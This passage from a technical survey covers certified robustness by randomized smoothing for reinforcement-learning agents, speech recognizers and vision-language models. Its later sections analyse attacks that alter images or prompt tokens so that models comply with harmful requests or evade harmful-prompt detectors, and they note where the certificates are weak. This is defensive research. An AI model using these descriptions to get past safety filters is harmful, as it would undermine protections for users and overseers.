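2. Describe an episode by its states, observations and actions, together with the offset at each step, which is the noise plus the perturbation. Compare the probability of the same record with and without the attack. The environment and the policy respond to a given offset in the same way in both cases, so their contributions cancel, and only the noise terms remain.
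3. Let the attacker spend whatever is left of the budget at the last step. The comparison then depends on a single number, the sum over all steps of the inner product of the perturbation and the offset.
4. Merge the last two perturbations into one of the same combined length. Given everything that happened earlier, the direction of a perturbation makes no difference, because Gaussian noise is the same in all directions. Repeat this until the whole budget sits in the first coordinate of the first observation.
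5. What remains is a Gaussian in one coordinate, shifted by B, and the formula follows.

The fourth step works because the variances add up to the same total however the attacker divides the budget. Without an attack, each term of the sum is normally distributed given the past, with variance σ²‖εₜ‖². These variances total σ²B², so the sum has the same normal distribution as if the attacker had used the whole budget in one step.

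Kumar and colleagues also show that the bound is the best possible given only p and B. Their example is a one-step game in which the policy picks the winning action whenever the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. Moving that coordinate by B lowers the probability of winning to exactly the bound. In the worst case, then, a fixed perturbation does as much damage as one that reacts to the noise. Reacting may still help the attacker in a particular game, but it can't lower the probability of winning below the bound.

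### From winning to expected return

When the return can take many values, the theorem applies at every threshold. The distribution-function bound for averages then gives a lower bound on the expected return.

In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The reward at step t is 1 exactly when the agent survives to step t, so the expected return is the sum of 200 survival probabilities. Kumar and colleagues computed a separate confidence bound for each probability instead of one confidence band for the whole distribution, and got slightly better certificates.

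For a nearly perfect policy, the choice matters more. Suppose that the pole stays up for all 200 steps in each of 10,000 test episodes. At 95% overall confidence, the certified expected returns are:

| Budget B | One band for the whole distribution | A separate limit for each step |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 177 | 197 |
| 2σ | 117 | 175 |
| 3σ | 43 | 112 |

Both columns use the same episodes. The band allows for an unseen failure rate of up to 1.4%, while the separate limits allow for only 0.08%. This difference matters because an attack can greatly increase a small failure rate.

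These are guarantees about averages. An agent with a certified winning probability of 61% may still lose any particular game.

### Results for Policy Smoothing

Kumar and colleagues tested four environments with 10,000 episodes each and 95% confidence:

| Environment | Observation | Length of an episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Four numbers | Up to 200 steps | Steps survived |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 image | About 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
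| Freeway | 84 × 84 image | 250 steps | Points scored |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity | Up to 999 steps | 1 if the car reaches its goal |

Mountain Car has a continuous action, the car's acceleration, but the certificate for the return works there without any change.

The agents used several recent frames at once. The attacker could perturb each frame only when it first appeared, and the same perturbation and noise stayed in the agent's memory afterwards. The budget therefore counts each frame once, however often the agent uses it. This threat model excludes attackers who can also rewrite the agent's memory.

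Kumar and colleagues also designed an attack to test unsmoothed agents. At each step, it looks for an action whose estimated value is well below that of the best action, and searches for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose it. To save its budget, the attack leaves the observation unchanged if the possible damage is below a threshold. They tried several thresholds and reported the most damaging one.

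In Pong and Cartpole, this attack pushed the ordinary agent's average return below the smoothed agent's certified minimum. The certificates are therefore strong enough to show that smoothing protects an agent against this attack in both tasks. The comparison included only ordinarily trained agents, so it doesn't show whether smoothing does better than training methods designed for robustness.

An unprotected Cartpole agent that took five frames (20 numbers) as input was much easier to attack than one that took a single frame (four numbers). A single frame is enough to play the game.

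Attacks on the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak. They adapted an attack on smoothed classifiers that averages over 128 noisy copies of the input to find a good perturbation. A smoothed classifier also averages over many noisy copies, so the attacker can predict its answer fairly well, but a smoothed agent acts on only one, and a perturbation that works on average may fail for the noise the agent draws.

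### Why long games get weak certificates

A full game of Pong continues until one player scores 21 points. The method failed on full games, where its certified minimum was no longer above the ordinary agent's score under attack.

The bound must hold even for a game in which a single perturbation affects all later rewards. In Pong, however, each round depends only weakly on the one before, through the positions of the paddles and the speed of the ball, so an attacker who wants to win many rounds has to use some of the perturbation budget on each.

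Suppose a match has 25 independent rounds and the agent wins each with probability 0.9. At B = σ, the bound guarantees a winning probability of 61% for each round, or about 15 wins on average. Like the separate count of certified pixels, this calculation assumes that the attacker can use the full budget on every prediction, when in fact the rounds share it. If the attacker divides the budget evenly, each round gets σ/5, which lowers the winning probability only to 86%, and the agent still wins about 21.5 rounds on average. A bound that used the connections between rounds could close part of this gap, but *Policy Smoothing* treats the environment as a black box.

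Adding more noise does not solve the problem. The total budget needed to attack every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds. To keep the guarantee, σ would have to grow at the same rate, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

### CROP's bounds from noisy episodes

In *CROP*, Wu and colleagues limit the attacker at each step instead of over the whole episode. Each observation may move by up to ε, so the total perturbation over H steps can reach ε√H. Their first two reward certificates use the same policy as *Policy Smoothing*, which acts on one noisy copy of each observation, and need a sample of complete noisy episodes.

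The mean bound takes the average return of these episodes and subtracts

0.80 (J_max − J_min) ε√H/σ,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest returns that the game allows. The factor is twice as large as necessary, because the average of a bounded output can change at a rate of at most 0.40 times its range per σ. With 500 steps, the subtraction exceeds the entire range once ε is above 0.056σ. Wu and colleagues themselves consider the mean bound too loose for practical use.

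The percentile bound applies the percentile lemma to the return, with ε√H as the size of the perturbation. At ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without attack. For an agent that wins 90% of its games, the 16th percentile is a win, so the median outcome is still a win under attack. In the same case, the mean bound guarantees a winning probability of only 10%, while the bound from *Policy Smoothing* guarantees 61%.

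The number of sampled episodes limits how large a perturbation the percentile bound can certify. With 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the bound can certify a median only up to ε√H = 3.4σ. For an episode of H = 500 steps, ε can be at most about 0.15σ. Most Pong agents could tolerate σ no higher than 0.03, so the largest certifiable perturbation for them is below 0.005 per step.

Both bounds in *CROP* hold against an adaptive attacker, although Wu and colleagues warn that neither can be applied to one, because their proof assumes that the noise for the whole episode is fixed beforehand. The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't need this assumption. An attacker who stays within ε at each step also stays within an episode budget of B = ε√H, and the policy is the same, so the lemma gives the identical percentile bound and a mean bound at least as strong as theirs.

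### Searching every sequence an attacker could force

*CROP*'s third certificate uses the policy that averages action values over the noise. At each step, this policy's radii show which actions an attacker can force. If the second-best action has a radius of 0.1 and the third-best has a radius of 0.3, an attacker with ε = 0.2 can force the second-best action but not the third-best.

The search starts at a given initial state and works as follows:

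1. List the actions that a perturbation of size ε could produce in the current state.
2. Try each of them in a simulator, move to the resulting state and repeat, until every path reaches the end of the episode.
3. Record the lowest return on any path. This is the certified return for ε.
4. Raise ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible somewhere, and explore only the new branches.

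When no reward is negative, the search can abandon a path as soon as its return reaches the lowest return found so far. To allow this, Wu and colleagues changed the scoring so that losing a ball no longer gives a negative reward. The search also reuses results for states it has already explored.

This certificate covers an adaptive attacker because it includes every action the attacker could force in every state. But it requires a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. Wu and colleagues obtain one by fixing the game's random seed. In real traffic, other drivers may behave differently each time, so the search would also have to follow every possible response.

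Deterministic games are also a doubtful test of robustness, because an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Attacks on its observations would then have no effect. Kumar and colleagues therefore used versions of the Atari games that sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an attacker can force either of two actions at each step, there are up to 1,024 paths after 10 steps and up to about 10⁶⁰ after 200. The experiments therefore used 200 steps for the Atari games and only 10 for Cartpole and highway driving. Some searches finished in a few hours, and others took four to five days.

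### What the search certified

The following certified returns for Freeway depend strongly on the noise. The SA-MDP results use the version with a convex relaxation.

| Perturbation at every step | Training method | σ | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | SA-MDP | 0.005 | 3 |
| 0.001 | SA-MDP | Large values | 1 |
| 1.2 | RadialRL | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.2 | RadialRL | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | RadialRL | 1.5 | 1 |
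| 1.5 | RadialRL | 4.0 | 0 |

A perturbation of 1.2 at each of 200 steps has a total size of 17, almost 23 times σ in the third row. No certificate based on whole noisy episodes could give a useful guarantee at that ratio. The search can give one because its policy averages out the noise at every step, so the attacker has to overcome the smoothing again each time. This takes 10,000 runs of the network per decision.

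In Pong, the search gave nonzero certificates only for small values of σ and ε. SA-MDP with the convex relaxation did best there, and RadialRL did best in Freeway.

Wu and colleagues checked their certificates with a ten-step gradient attack on every observation. The returns under attack never fell below the certified minimum. The percentile bound was much closer to these returns than the mean bound was. For the search, the gap was zero over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which means that the attack found the worst case and the certificate is exact there. In highway driving, a clear gap remained for RadialRL and CARRL at high noise levels, so either the attack or the certificate could be improved.

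Each state's radii hold with 95% confidence, but the full certificate from the search holds with less. Wu and colleagues give its confidence as 0.95^N, where N is the number of explored states that the attacker could perturb. This is below 50% at 14 states and below 1% at 100. They argue that N is usually small because real attackers can perturb only a few steps, but their threat model allows a perturbation at every step.

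Slightly stricter limits would solve this. For 10,000 limits to all hold at once with 95% confidence, the correction to each average value would have to grow from 1.2% to 2.5% of the value range. But near the edge of a radius, sampling error could still make the deployed policy take an action that the search had ruled out.

### Converting between the two kinds of budget

A per-step limit and a per-episode limit describe different attackers, but a certificate for either one also covers some attacks of the other kind. An attacker limited to B over the episode can perturb any one step by at most B, so a certificate for ε = B at every step covers that attacker. A certificate for an episode limit of B covers an attacker who can perturb all H steps only when the per-step limit is at most B/√H.

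The next table shows how quickly the required noise grows. The last column gives the noise needed to keep a 90% winning probability above 61% when the attacker may move every observation by 0.1.

| Steps | Size per step at B = σ | σ needed for 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100σ | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.071σ | 1.4 |
| 500 | 0.045σ | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.032σ | 3.2 |

An episode budget suits an attacker who risks discovery with every change or can interfere only briefly. A per-step limit better models a sticker on a camera lens, which affects every image equally.

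The guarantees differ in other ways too:

| Certificate | Attacker's limit | Environment | Guaranteed quantity | Noisy copies per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy Smoothing* | B over the episode | May be random | Expected return or winning probability | 1 |
| *CROP*, mean and percentile | ε at each step | May be random | Expected return or a percentile | 1 |
| *CROP*, search | ε at each step | Deterministic, one starting state | Return of the episode | 10,000 |

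Even the two papers' Freeway results are not comparable. Kumar and colleagues ran 250 steps of a version with random action repeats. Wu and colleagues fixed the randomness and ran 500 steps for the first two certificates and 200 for the search.

### Other norms and attacks on actions

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) keeps the policy and the episode budget of *Policy Smoothing* but bounds the expected return differently. An attack changes the probability distribution over episodes. The paper measures this change with an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The budget limits the divergence, so the certificate is the lowest expected return of any distribution within that limit.

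The search over all distributions has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers. Any values of these numbers give a valid lower bound, but some give a tighter bound than others. Mu and colleagues choose the values using 1,000 noisy episodes, then compute the bound from 10,000 new ones at 99% confidence.

For l2 attacks, they use the hockey-stick divergence, which measures how far an event's probability under attack can exceed λ times its probability without one. Suppose that an agent loses 10% of its games when not attacked and that B = σ. For λ = 2.19, the divergence is 0.17, so under attack the agent loses at most 2.19 × 10% + 17%, or 39%, and wins at least 61%, the same figure that *Policy Smoothing* gives. Other values of λ give weaker guarantees, such as 52% for λ = 1.

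Mu and colleagues nevertheless report tighter l2 certificates than *Policy Smoothing*, especially in Freeway, though the difference shrinks as σ grows. They attribute the gain to using the returns directly instead of dividing them into thresholds. But with exact probabilities, no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns and the l2 budget can beat the distribution-function bound. This is because the one-step game that proves the winning bound tight can be extended so that the return falls steadily as the noisy coordinate rises, and a single attack then reaches the distribution-function bound at every threshold. A real improvement could come only from the choice of thresholds or the correction for sampling error.

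The constraints in this calculation use the lowest possible return of an episode. Using the lowest return in the sample instead could also make the certificate too high. If a Cartpole agent survived all 200 steps in every sampled episode, the sample minimum would give a certificate of about 200 for any attack budget, because the calculation would leave out the rare failures that an attack can make common.

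For l1 attacks, the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the observations. Mu and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Their formula is probably misprinted, since it gives 0.32 instead of 0 when there is no perturbation. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance ε apart, the correct value is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

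This extension adds little with Gaussian noise. The l2 size of a perturbation is never larger than its l1 size, so an l2 certificate already covers every l1 attack with the same budget. The l2 certificate is also stronger. For the agent that wins 90% of its games and a budget of σ, it guarantees a win rate of 61%, while total variation guarantees 52%.

The certificate for attacks on actions applies when the attacker changes up to k of the agent's actions and leaves the observations alone. Noise on the observations does not protect against this, so at each step, in both training and use, the agent takes a wrong action at random with probability r.

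The simplest version of the argument uses an agent with two actions and r below one half. Whichever action the attacker forces, the agent would have taken it anyway with probability at least r, so forcing k actions makes a failure at most 1/rᵏ times as likely. With r = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1% without an attack, the rate is at most 1.1% after two forced actions, 12% after four and 41% after five. With r = 0.1, the bound is 10% after two forced actions and 100% after three, so there is no guarantee for three.

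Mu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of taking its largest value, and tune the power to get the best bound. In Cartpole, which has two actions, they tested the agents with an attack that intervenes when the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. A higher r improved robustness, but it also makes the agent err more often when nobody is attacking. This may be acceptable for balancing a simulated pole, where the next move can correct an error, but would be hard to justify in a vehicle.

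## Generative models: text, speech and vision-language answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, much as a policy's later observations depend on its earlier actions. A lower bound on an episode's total reward is a useful guarantee for a policy, but generated text has no such number, so the first problem is to decide what an attack must leave unchanged.

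### Why free text resists the earlier methods

Requiring the same words every time is too strict. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, ran speech recognizers on 100 noisy copies of a recording and typically got 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. Open-ended questions are even harder because many different answers are equally good.

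Certifying each token separately fails too. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If an attack changes the third, the model generates the rest from different text, and the certificate no longer applies. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore distinguishes stability (no token changes) from validity (the output stays outside a defined set of harmful outputs). A changed token may be harmless, as when safe cleaning instructions start with a different word, or dangerous, as when one digit of a dose changes. The paper's certificates cover tampering with training data, but the distinction also applies to altered inputs.

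A generative model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so its answers are random. The shift bound still holds, because the probability that the model's answer to a noisy input satisfies an event is a number between 0 and 1, and the bound covers such scores. Sampling one answer independently for each noisy copy is enough to estimate p, which averages over both the noise and the model's randomness.

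That randomness can reduce the certified radius. If a model answers harmfully 10% of the time whatever the image shows, no attack on the image can change that rate, but p is 0.9 and the certified radius is only 1.28σ. Certifying that most answers are harmless also guarantees little about any single answer. At ε = σ, the same certificate allows up to 39% of answers to be harmful, so an attacker who asks five times could have a more than 90% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the separate problem of bounding the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed, unperturbed prompt.

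Researchers have tried certifying a judgment about the answer, merging the noisy answers into one, and bounding the distance between answers.

### Certifying a verdict on the answer

Seferis and colleagues, who add noise only to the image in a prompt, have a judging model, or oracle, sort the answers into classes. They describe three kinds of class:

- The answer is harmful or harmless.
- The answer is one of a robot's discrete commands, such as "open gripper". The oracle then only has to correct typing errors.
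- The answer means the same as an earlier one. The oracle compares each new answer with those already seen and either adds a vote to a match or starts a new class. The answer with the most votes wins.

The model and the oracle together form a classifier, so the usual certificate applies to the winning class.

In the first case, the smoothed model returns a verdict rather than the answer the user wanted, a mismatch that Seferis and colleagues acknowledge. If a system used the verdict to approve the model's answer to the original image, the certificate would not cover that answer.

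Grouping by meaning is less secure than the first two cases because the classes depend on which answers come first, which an attack can change. Equivalence in meaning may also not be transitive, since a series of small rewordings can end in a different claim. The algorithm also uses the same samples to choose the winner and estimate its probability. A safer procedure would choose one answer from a first batch, then use fresh samples to certify the event that the oracle labels a new answer equivalent to the chosen one.

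### When the oracle makes mistakes

Let q be the probability that the oracle reports "harmless", p the probability that the answer really is harmless, and e the oracle's error rate. If the oracle makes both kinds of mistake equally often, then q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and solving for p gives

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

Replacing q with its lower confidence limit gives a lower limit on p. For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944, which raises the radius from 1.28σ to 1.59σ. The correction helps because symmetric mistakes pull the observed share q toward one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that even if the error rate e is unknown, q is still safe to use in place of p as long as q is above one half and e is below it.

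This conclusion depends on the symmetry. Suppose an oracle never flags a harmless answer but misses 20% of the harmful ones. If 45% of the answers are harmless, the oracle's overall error rate is only 11%, but it labels 56% of the answers as harmless. The procedure then certifies "harmless" with a radius of 0.15σ, although most of the answers are harmful.

A one-sided correction avoids this. If the oracle misses at most a share m of the harmful answers, then p is at least (q − m)/(1 − m), regardless of how many false alarms it raises. For q = 0.95 and m = 0.2, the radius falls only from 1.64σ to 1.53σ. The limit m only needs to hold for answers to noisy copies of the original image, because the shift bound applies to the true probability of a harmless answer, not to the oracle's report.

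Finding m is the hard part. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a judge's average error over a distribution of prompts and responses, and the bound has to be recomputed if deployment changes that distribution, as adding heavy noise to the images could. A bound on average error is also not enough to certify one prompt, since a judge with a 2% error rate could be wrong about every answer to one prompt in 50.

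### Samples and results for vision-language models

Generating an answer takes much longer than classifying an image, so Seferis and colleagues studied how much radius a smaller sample would lose. If most inputs have p above 0.7, the average radii from n and N samples have a ratio of about

(1 − 1.64z/√n) / (1 − 1.64z/√N),

where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), or 3.29 for α = 0.001. By this formula, 100 samples give 49% of the radius that 10,000 would give.

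They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that answers questions about images, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The oracle was Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The prompts were harmful requests from earlier research in which altered images had made vision-language models comply. The average radius with 100 samples was about half the radius with 10,000 samples and about 60% of the radius with 1,000, close to the formula's predictions. Certified accuracy with 100 samples was about 15% lower than with 10,000.

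The ratio is less reliable for an individual prompt than Seferis and colleagues suggest. If 70% of the answers are harmless, 100 samples typically give about a fifth of the radius that 10,000 samples give. One of the four prompts they show in detail got no certificate because the model mostly answered harmfully even without an attack.

With four graphics cards processing the copies in parallel, 50 samples took about 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. With 10,000 samples, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. The radius at that sample size cannot exceed 1.6, even if every answer is harmless. A radius of 1.6 covers a change of about one brightness level to every value in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

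The test favored smoothing because the image can be unrelated to the request. A model can refuse to help with a robbery no matter how noisy the attached image is. Questions about what the image shows would be a harder test, since noise at σ = 0.5 may hide details needed for the answer.

### Voting word by word

Olivier and Raj combine the noisy transcripts themselves. They use ROVER, a program that the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to merge the outputs of different speech recognizers, and apply it to repeated runs of a single recognizer:

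1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the recording for each run and transcribe it.
2. Align the transcripts one after another, using the timing of the words and allowing for missing, extra and substituted words.
3. At each position, keep the word that occurs in the most transcripts.

For example, "the hat sat down", "the cat sat town" and "a cat sat down" yield "the cat sat down", which no run produced.

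The table gives word error rates on unattacked recordings from LibriSpeech, a speech dataset. The word error rate is the number of word edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. The recognizer, DeepSpeech2, has an error rate of 9.7% without noise.

| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy run | 27% | 63% |
| Most common of 100 whole transcripts | 27% | 69% |
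| Average of the network's scores over 100 runs | 25% | 62% |
| Word vote over 16 runs | 20% | 50% |
| Trained on noise, one noisy run | 11% | 16% |
| Trained on noise, word vote over 16 runs | 9% | 12% |

For speech recognition, voting on words helps, but training on noisy speech helps much more, and voting on whole transcripts is useless. A filter that removes noise can partly replace the training. With one noisy run at σ = 0.02, the filter lowered the error rate from 63% to 33%.

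The vote did little to reduce errors under attack. In a test on 100 recordings, an attack 30 decibels quieter than the speech raised the undefended recognizer's error rate to 89%. With training and noise of σ = 0.02, the rate was 46% with or without the vote. When the attack was 25 decibels quieter than the speech, the rate was 64% without the vote and 60% with it. The robustness came from the noise and the training, while the vote mainly recovered some of the accuracy lost on unattacked recordings.

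Olivier and Raj describe their strongest defense as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. The claim is more accurate for attacks that force a chosen sentence than for attacks that only garble the transcript. For DeepSpeech2, the trained defense at σ = 0.02 raised the noise needed to force a sentence from 27 to 8 decibels below the speech, which is clearly audible. But a garbling attack with noise 25 decibels below the speech still left 60% of the words wrong, and Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to hear once it is more than about 20 to 25 decibels below the speech.

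These results are empirical, but Olivier and Raj prove a related bound for single noisy runs. If a noisy run produces a transcript within word error rate k of some sentence with probability p, then more than half of the runs still do so after any perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). This bound is the classifier certificate applied to the event that the transcript is within k of that sentence.

The bound does not extend to the voted transcript. Suppose 51% of the runs each get 10% of the words wrong, and the other 49% all return the same completely wrong sentence. If the errors in the first group are spread evenly and match the words of that sentence, the wrong word gets 54% of the votes at every position. Every word of the voted transcript is then wrong, although most runs get 90% of the words right.

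Olivier and Raj never computed a certified radius because doing so would take thousands of runs per recording and the radius would probably be too small to matter. For a ten-second recording with 16,000 values per second, noise of σ = 0.02 has a length of about 400σ. Even if 10,000 runs all passed the test, the certified radius would be 3.2σ at α = 0.001, roughly 50 decibels quieter than the speech. The weakest attack they tested was 35 decibels quieter than the speech, more than five times as large as that radius.

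### Bounding the distance between answers

Olivier and Raj suggest that center smoothing, which already gave bounds for images, might give a better guarantee for transcripts. The method applies because the number of word edits between two texts is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It also returns a sentence that the model produced. If 89% of 10,000 noisy transcripts are within two edits of the central one, the certificate at ε = σ allows up to six edits. Six edits could be acceptable in a long dictation, but a single edit can turn "switch it on" into "switch it off".

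A small distance between two texts' embeddings guarantees only that the encoder, the network that computes them, places the texts near each other, not that they have similar meanings. For a given text, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) compares the largest distance that any harmless rewording moves the embedding with the smallest distance that any edit to the meaning moves it. Such edits include adding a negation, changing a name or quantity, or reversing who did what to whom. A useful encoder keeps the first distance small and the second large.

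An output bound can rule out a change of meaning only if it is smaller than the distance between the embeddings of the original and changed answers. Suppose negating an answer gives an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, which is a distance of 0.32 between unit vectors. Center smoothing triples the radius of its ball to get the bound, so that radius must be below 0.105, and nearly all the noisy answers need a cosine similarity above 0.994 with the central one. If harmless rewordings have similarities of around 0.9, they would make the bound too large even though the meaning stayed the same.

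Even a small enough bound covers only the listed edits. An answer with a different error, such as an invented source, might have an embedding just as close to the original, so the certificate would still be true but would not protect the reader from that error.

### When the attacker changes words

The certificates so far in this section cover changes to an image or a recording. Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to text, because there is usually no word halfway between two others. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding noise to the prompt's word embeddings, but an attacker replaces whole words, and one replacement can move an embedding a long way. Smoothing for text therefore masks, deletes or replaces tokens at random, and the radius is the number of tokens an attacker may change.

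Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a detector that flags harmful prompts. In the simplest version, each token is masked with probability β before the detector reads the prompt. If the attacker has changed d tokens, the noisy versions of the original and altered prompts match whenever the masks cover all d of them, which happens with probability βᵈ. In the worst case, the detector never flags the other versions of the altered prompt. If it flags the original with probability p, it therefore flags the altered prompt with probability at least

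p − (1 − βᵈ).

With β = 0.1 and a detector that always flags the original, this floor falls to 10% after one changed token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A majority vote needs more than 50%, so it could not certify even one change.

Chen and colleagues therefore flag a prompt if the probability that the detector flags a noisy copy of it is above 0.0046%, or about one in 22,000. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts and warn that their choice does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. A certified prompt may look safe to the detector in 99.99% of its noisy copies. Because the threshold is so low, a deployed system would need tens of thousands of runs per prompt to apply the rule reliably.

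They tested 50 harmful requests with β = 0.1, using a million noisy copies of each and 99% confidence per request. The detectors were general language models instructed to classify prompts. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of masking them gives a similar certificate, which is at least as strong for the same p unless β is almost 1.

| Detector | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
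|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A radius of two tokens is small, but the requests were short. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens could change before a request might stop being harmful. A much larger radius would require the detector to flag prompts that no longer ask for anything harmful. But the results depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 10% reduced the average radius to zero on the configurations they checked, as the formula predicts for β = 0.1.

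Another test left the first ten tokens of each prompt fixed and let the attacker replace tokens in the rest, which included added padding. With masking and Llama-3-8B, the average radius was close to the highest value that the formula allows:

| Masking probability β | Highest possible radius | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 |

The certificate here depends mostly on β and the threshold. At β = 1, the radius is infinite because the detector receives only the first ten tokens, and everything the user wrote after them is hidden as well.

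These figures concern the verdict on the prompt, not the generated answer. Chen and colleagues also define a certificate for answers, in which an oracle judges what the model writes in response to each noisy prompt, but they consider it difficult in practice. The masking formula shows one reason. A filter can act on a 0.0046% chance of harm, but an answer needs a much higher chance of being safe. Keeping a majority of the answers safe after two changed tokens requires β above 0.71, which leaves the model with less than 30% of the question, rarely enough to answer it well.

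SmoothLLM, an earlier defense, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the vote withstands an attack. If each of ten copies produces a harmless answer with probability 0.8, at least half do so with probability 99.4%. But this calculation takes as given each copy's probability of a harmless answer under attack, which a certificate would have to bound. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack fails once enough of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, object that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and replace it with a probability of failure based on measured attacks. Their guarantee is more realistic, but a new kind of attack might not follow the measured pattern.

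Other text certificates mainly change the type of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a class label, and it masks some words and replaces them with similar ones to preserve more of the meaning. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random, at an adaptable rate.

An attacker may also change the text and the image together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* shows that a combined attack can stay within the radii of separate text and image certificates and still change the verdict. Its joint certificate compares how likely each noisy text-image pair is with and without the attack. The main test used pairs whose text and image a safety filter classified as harmless separately but harmful together.

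With the same 0.0046% threshold, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, and 3.99 when the attacker could change only the image. The average text budget was 3.07 tokens when the attacker could add tokens, but 0.33 when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, because one or two words often determine whether a pair is harmful. Each input took about 500 seconds on one graphics card.
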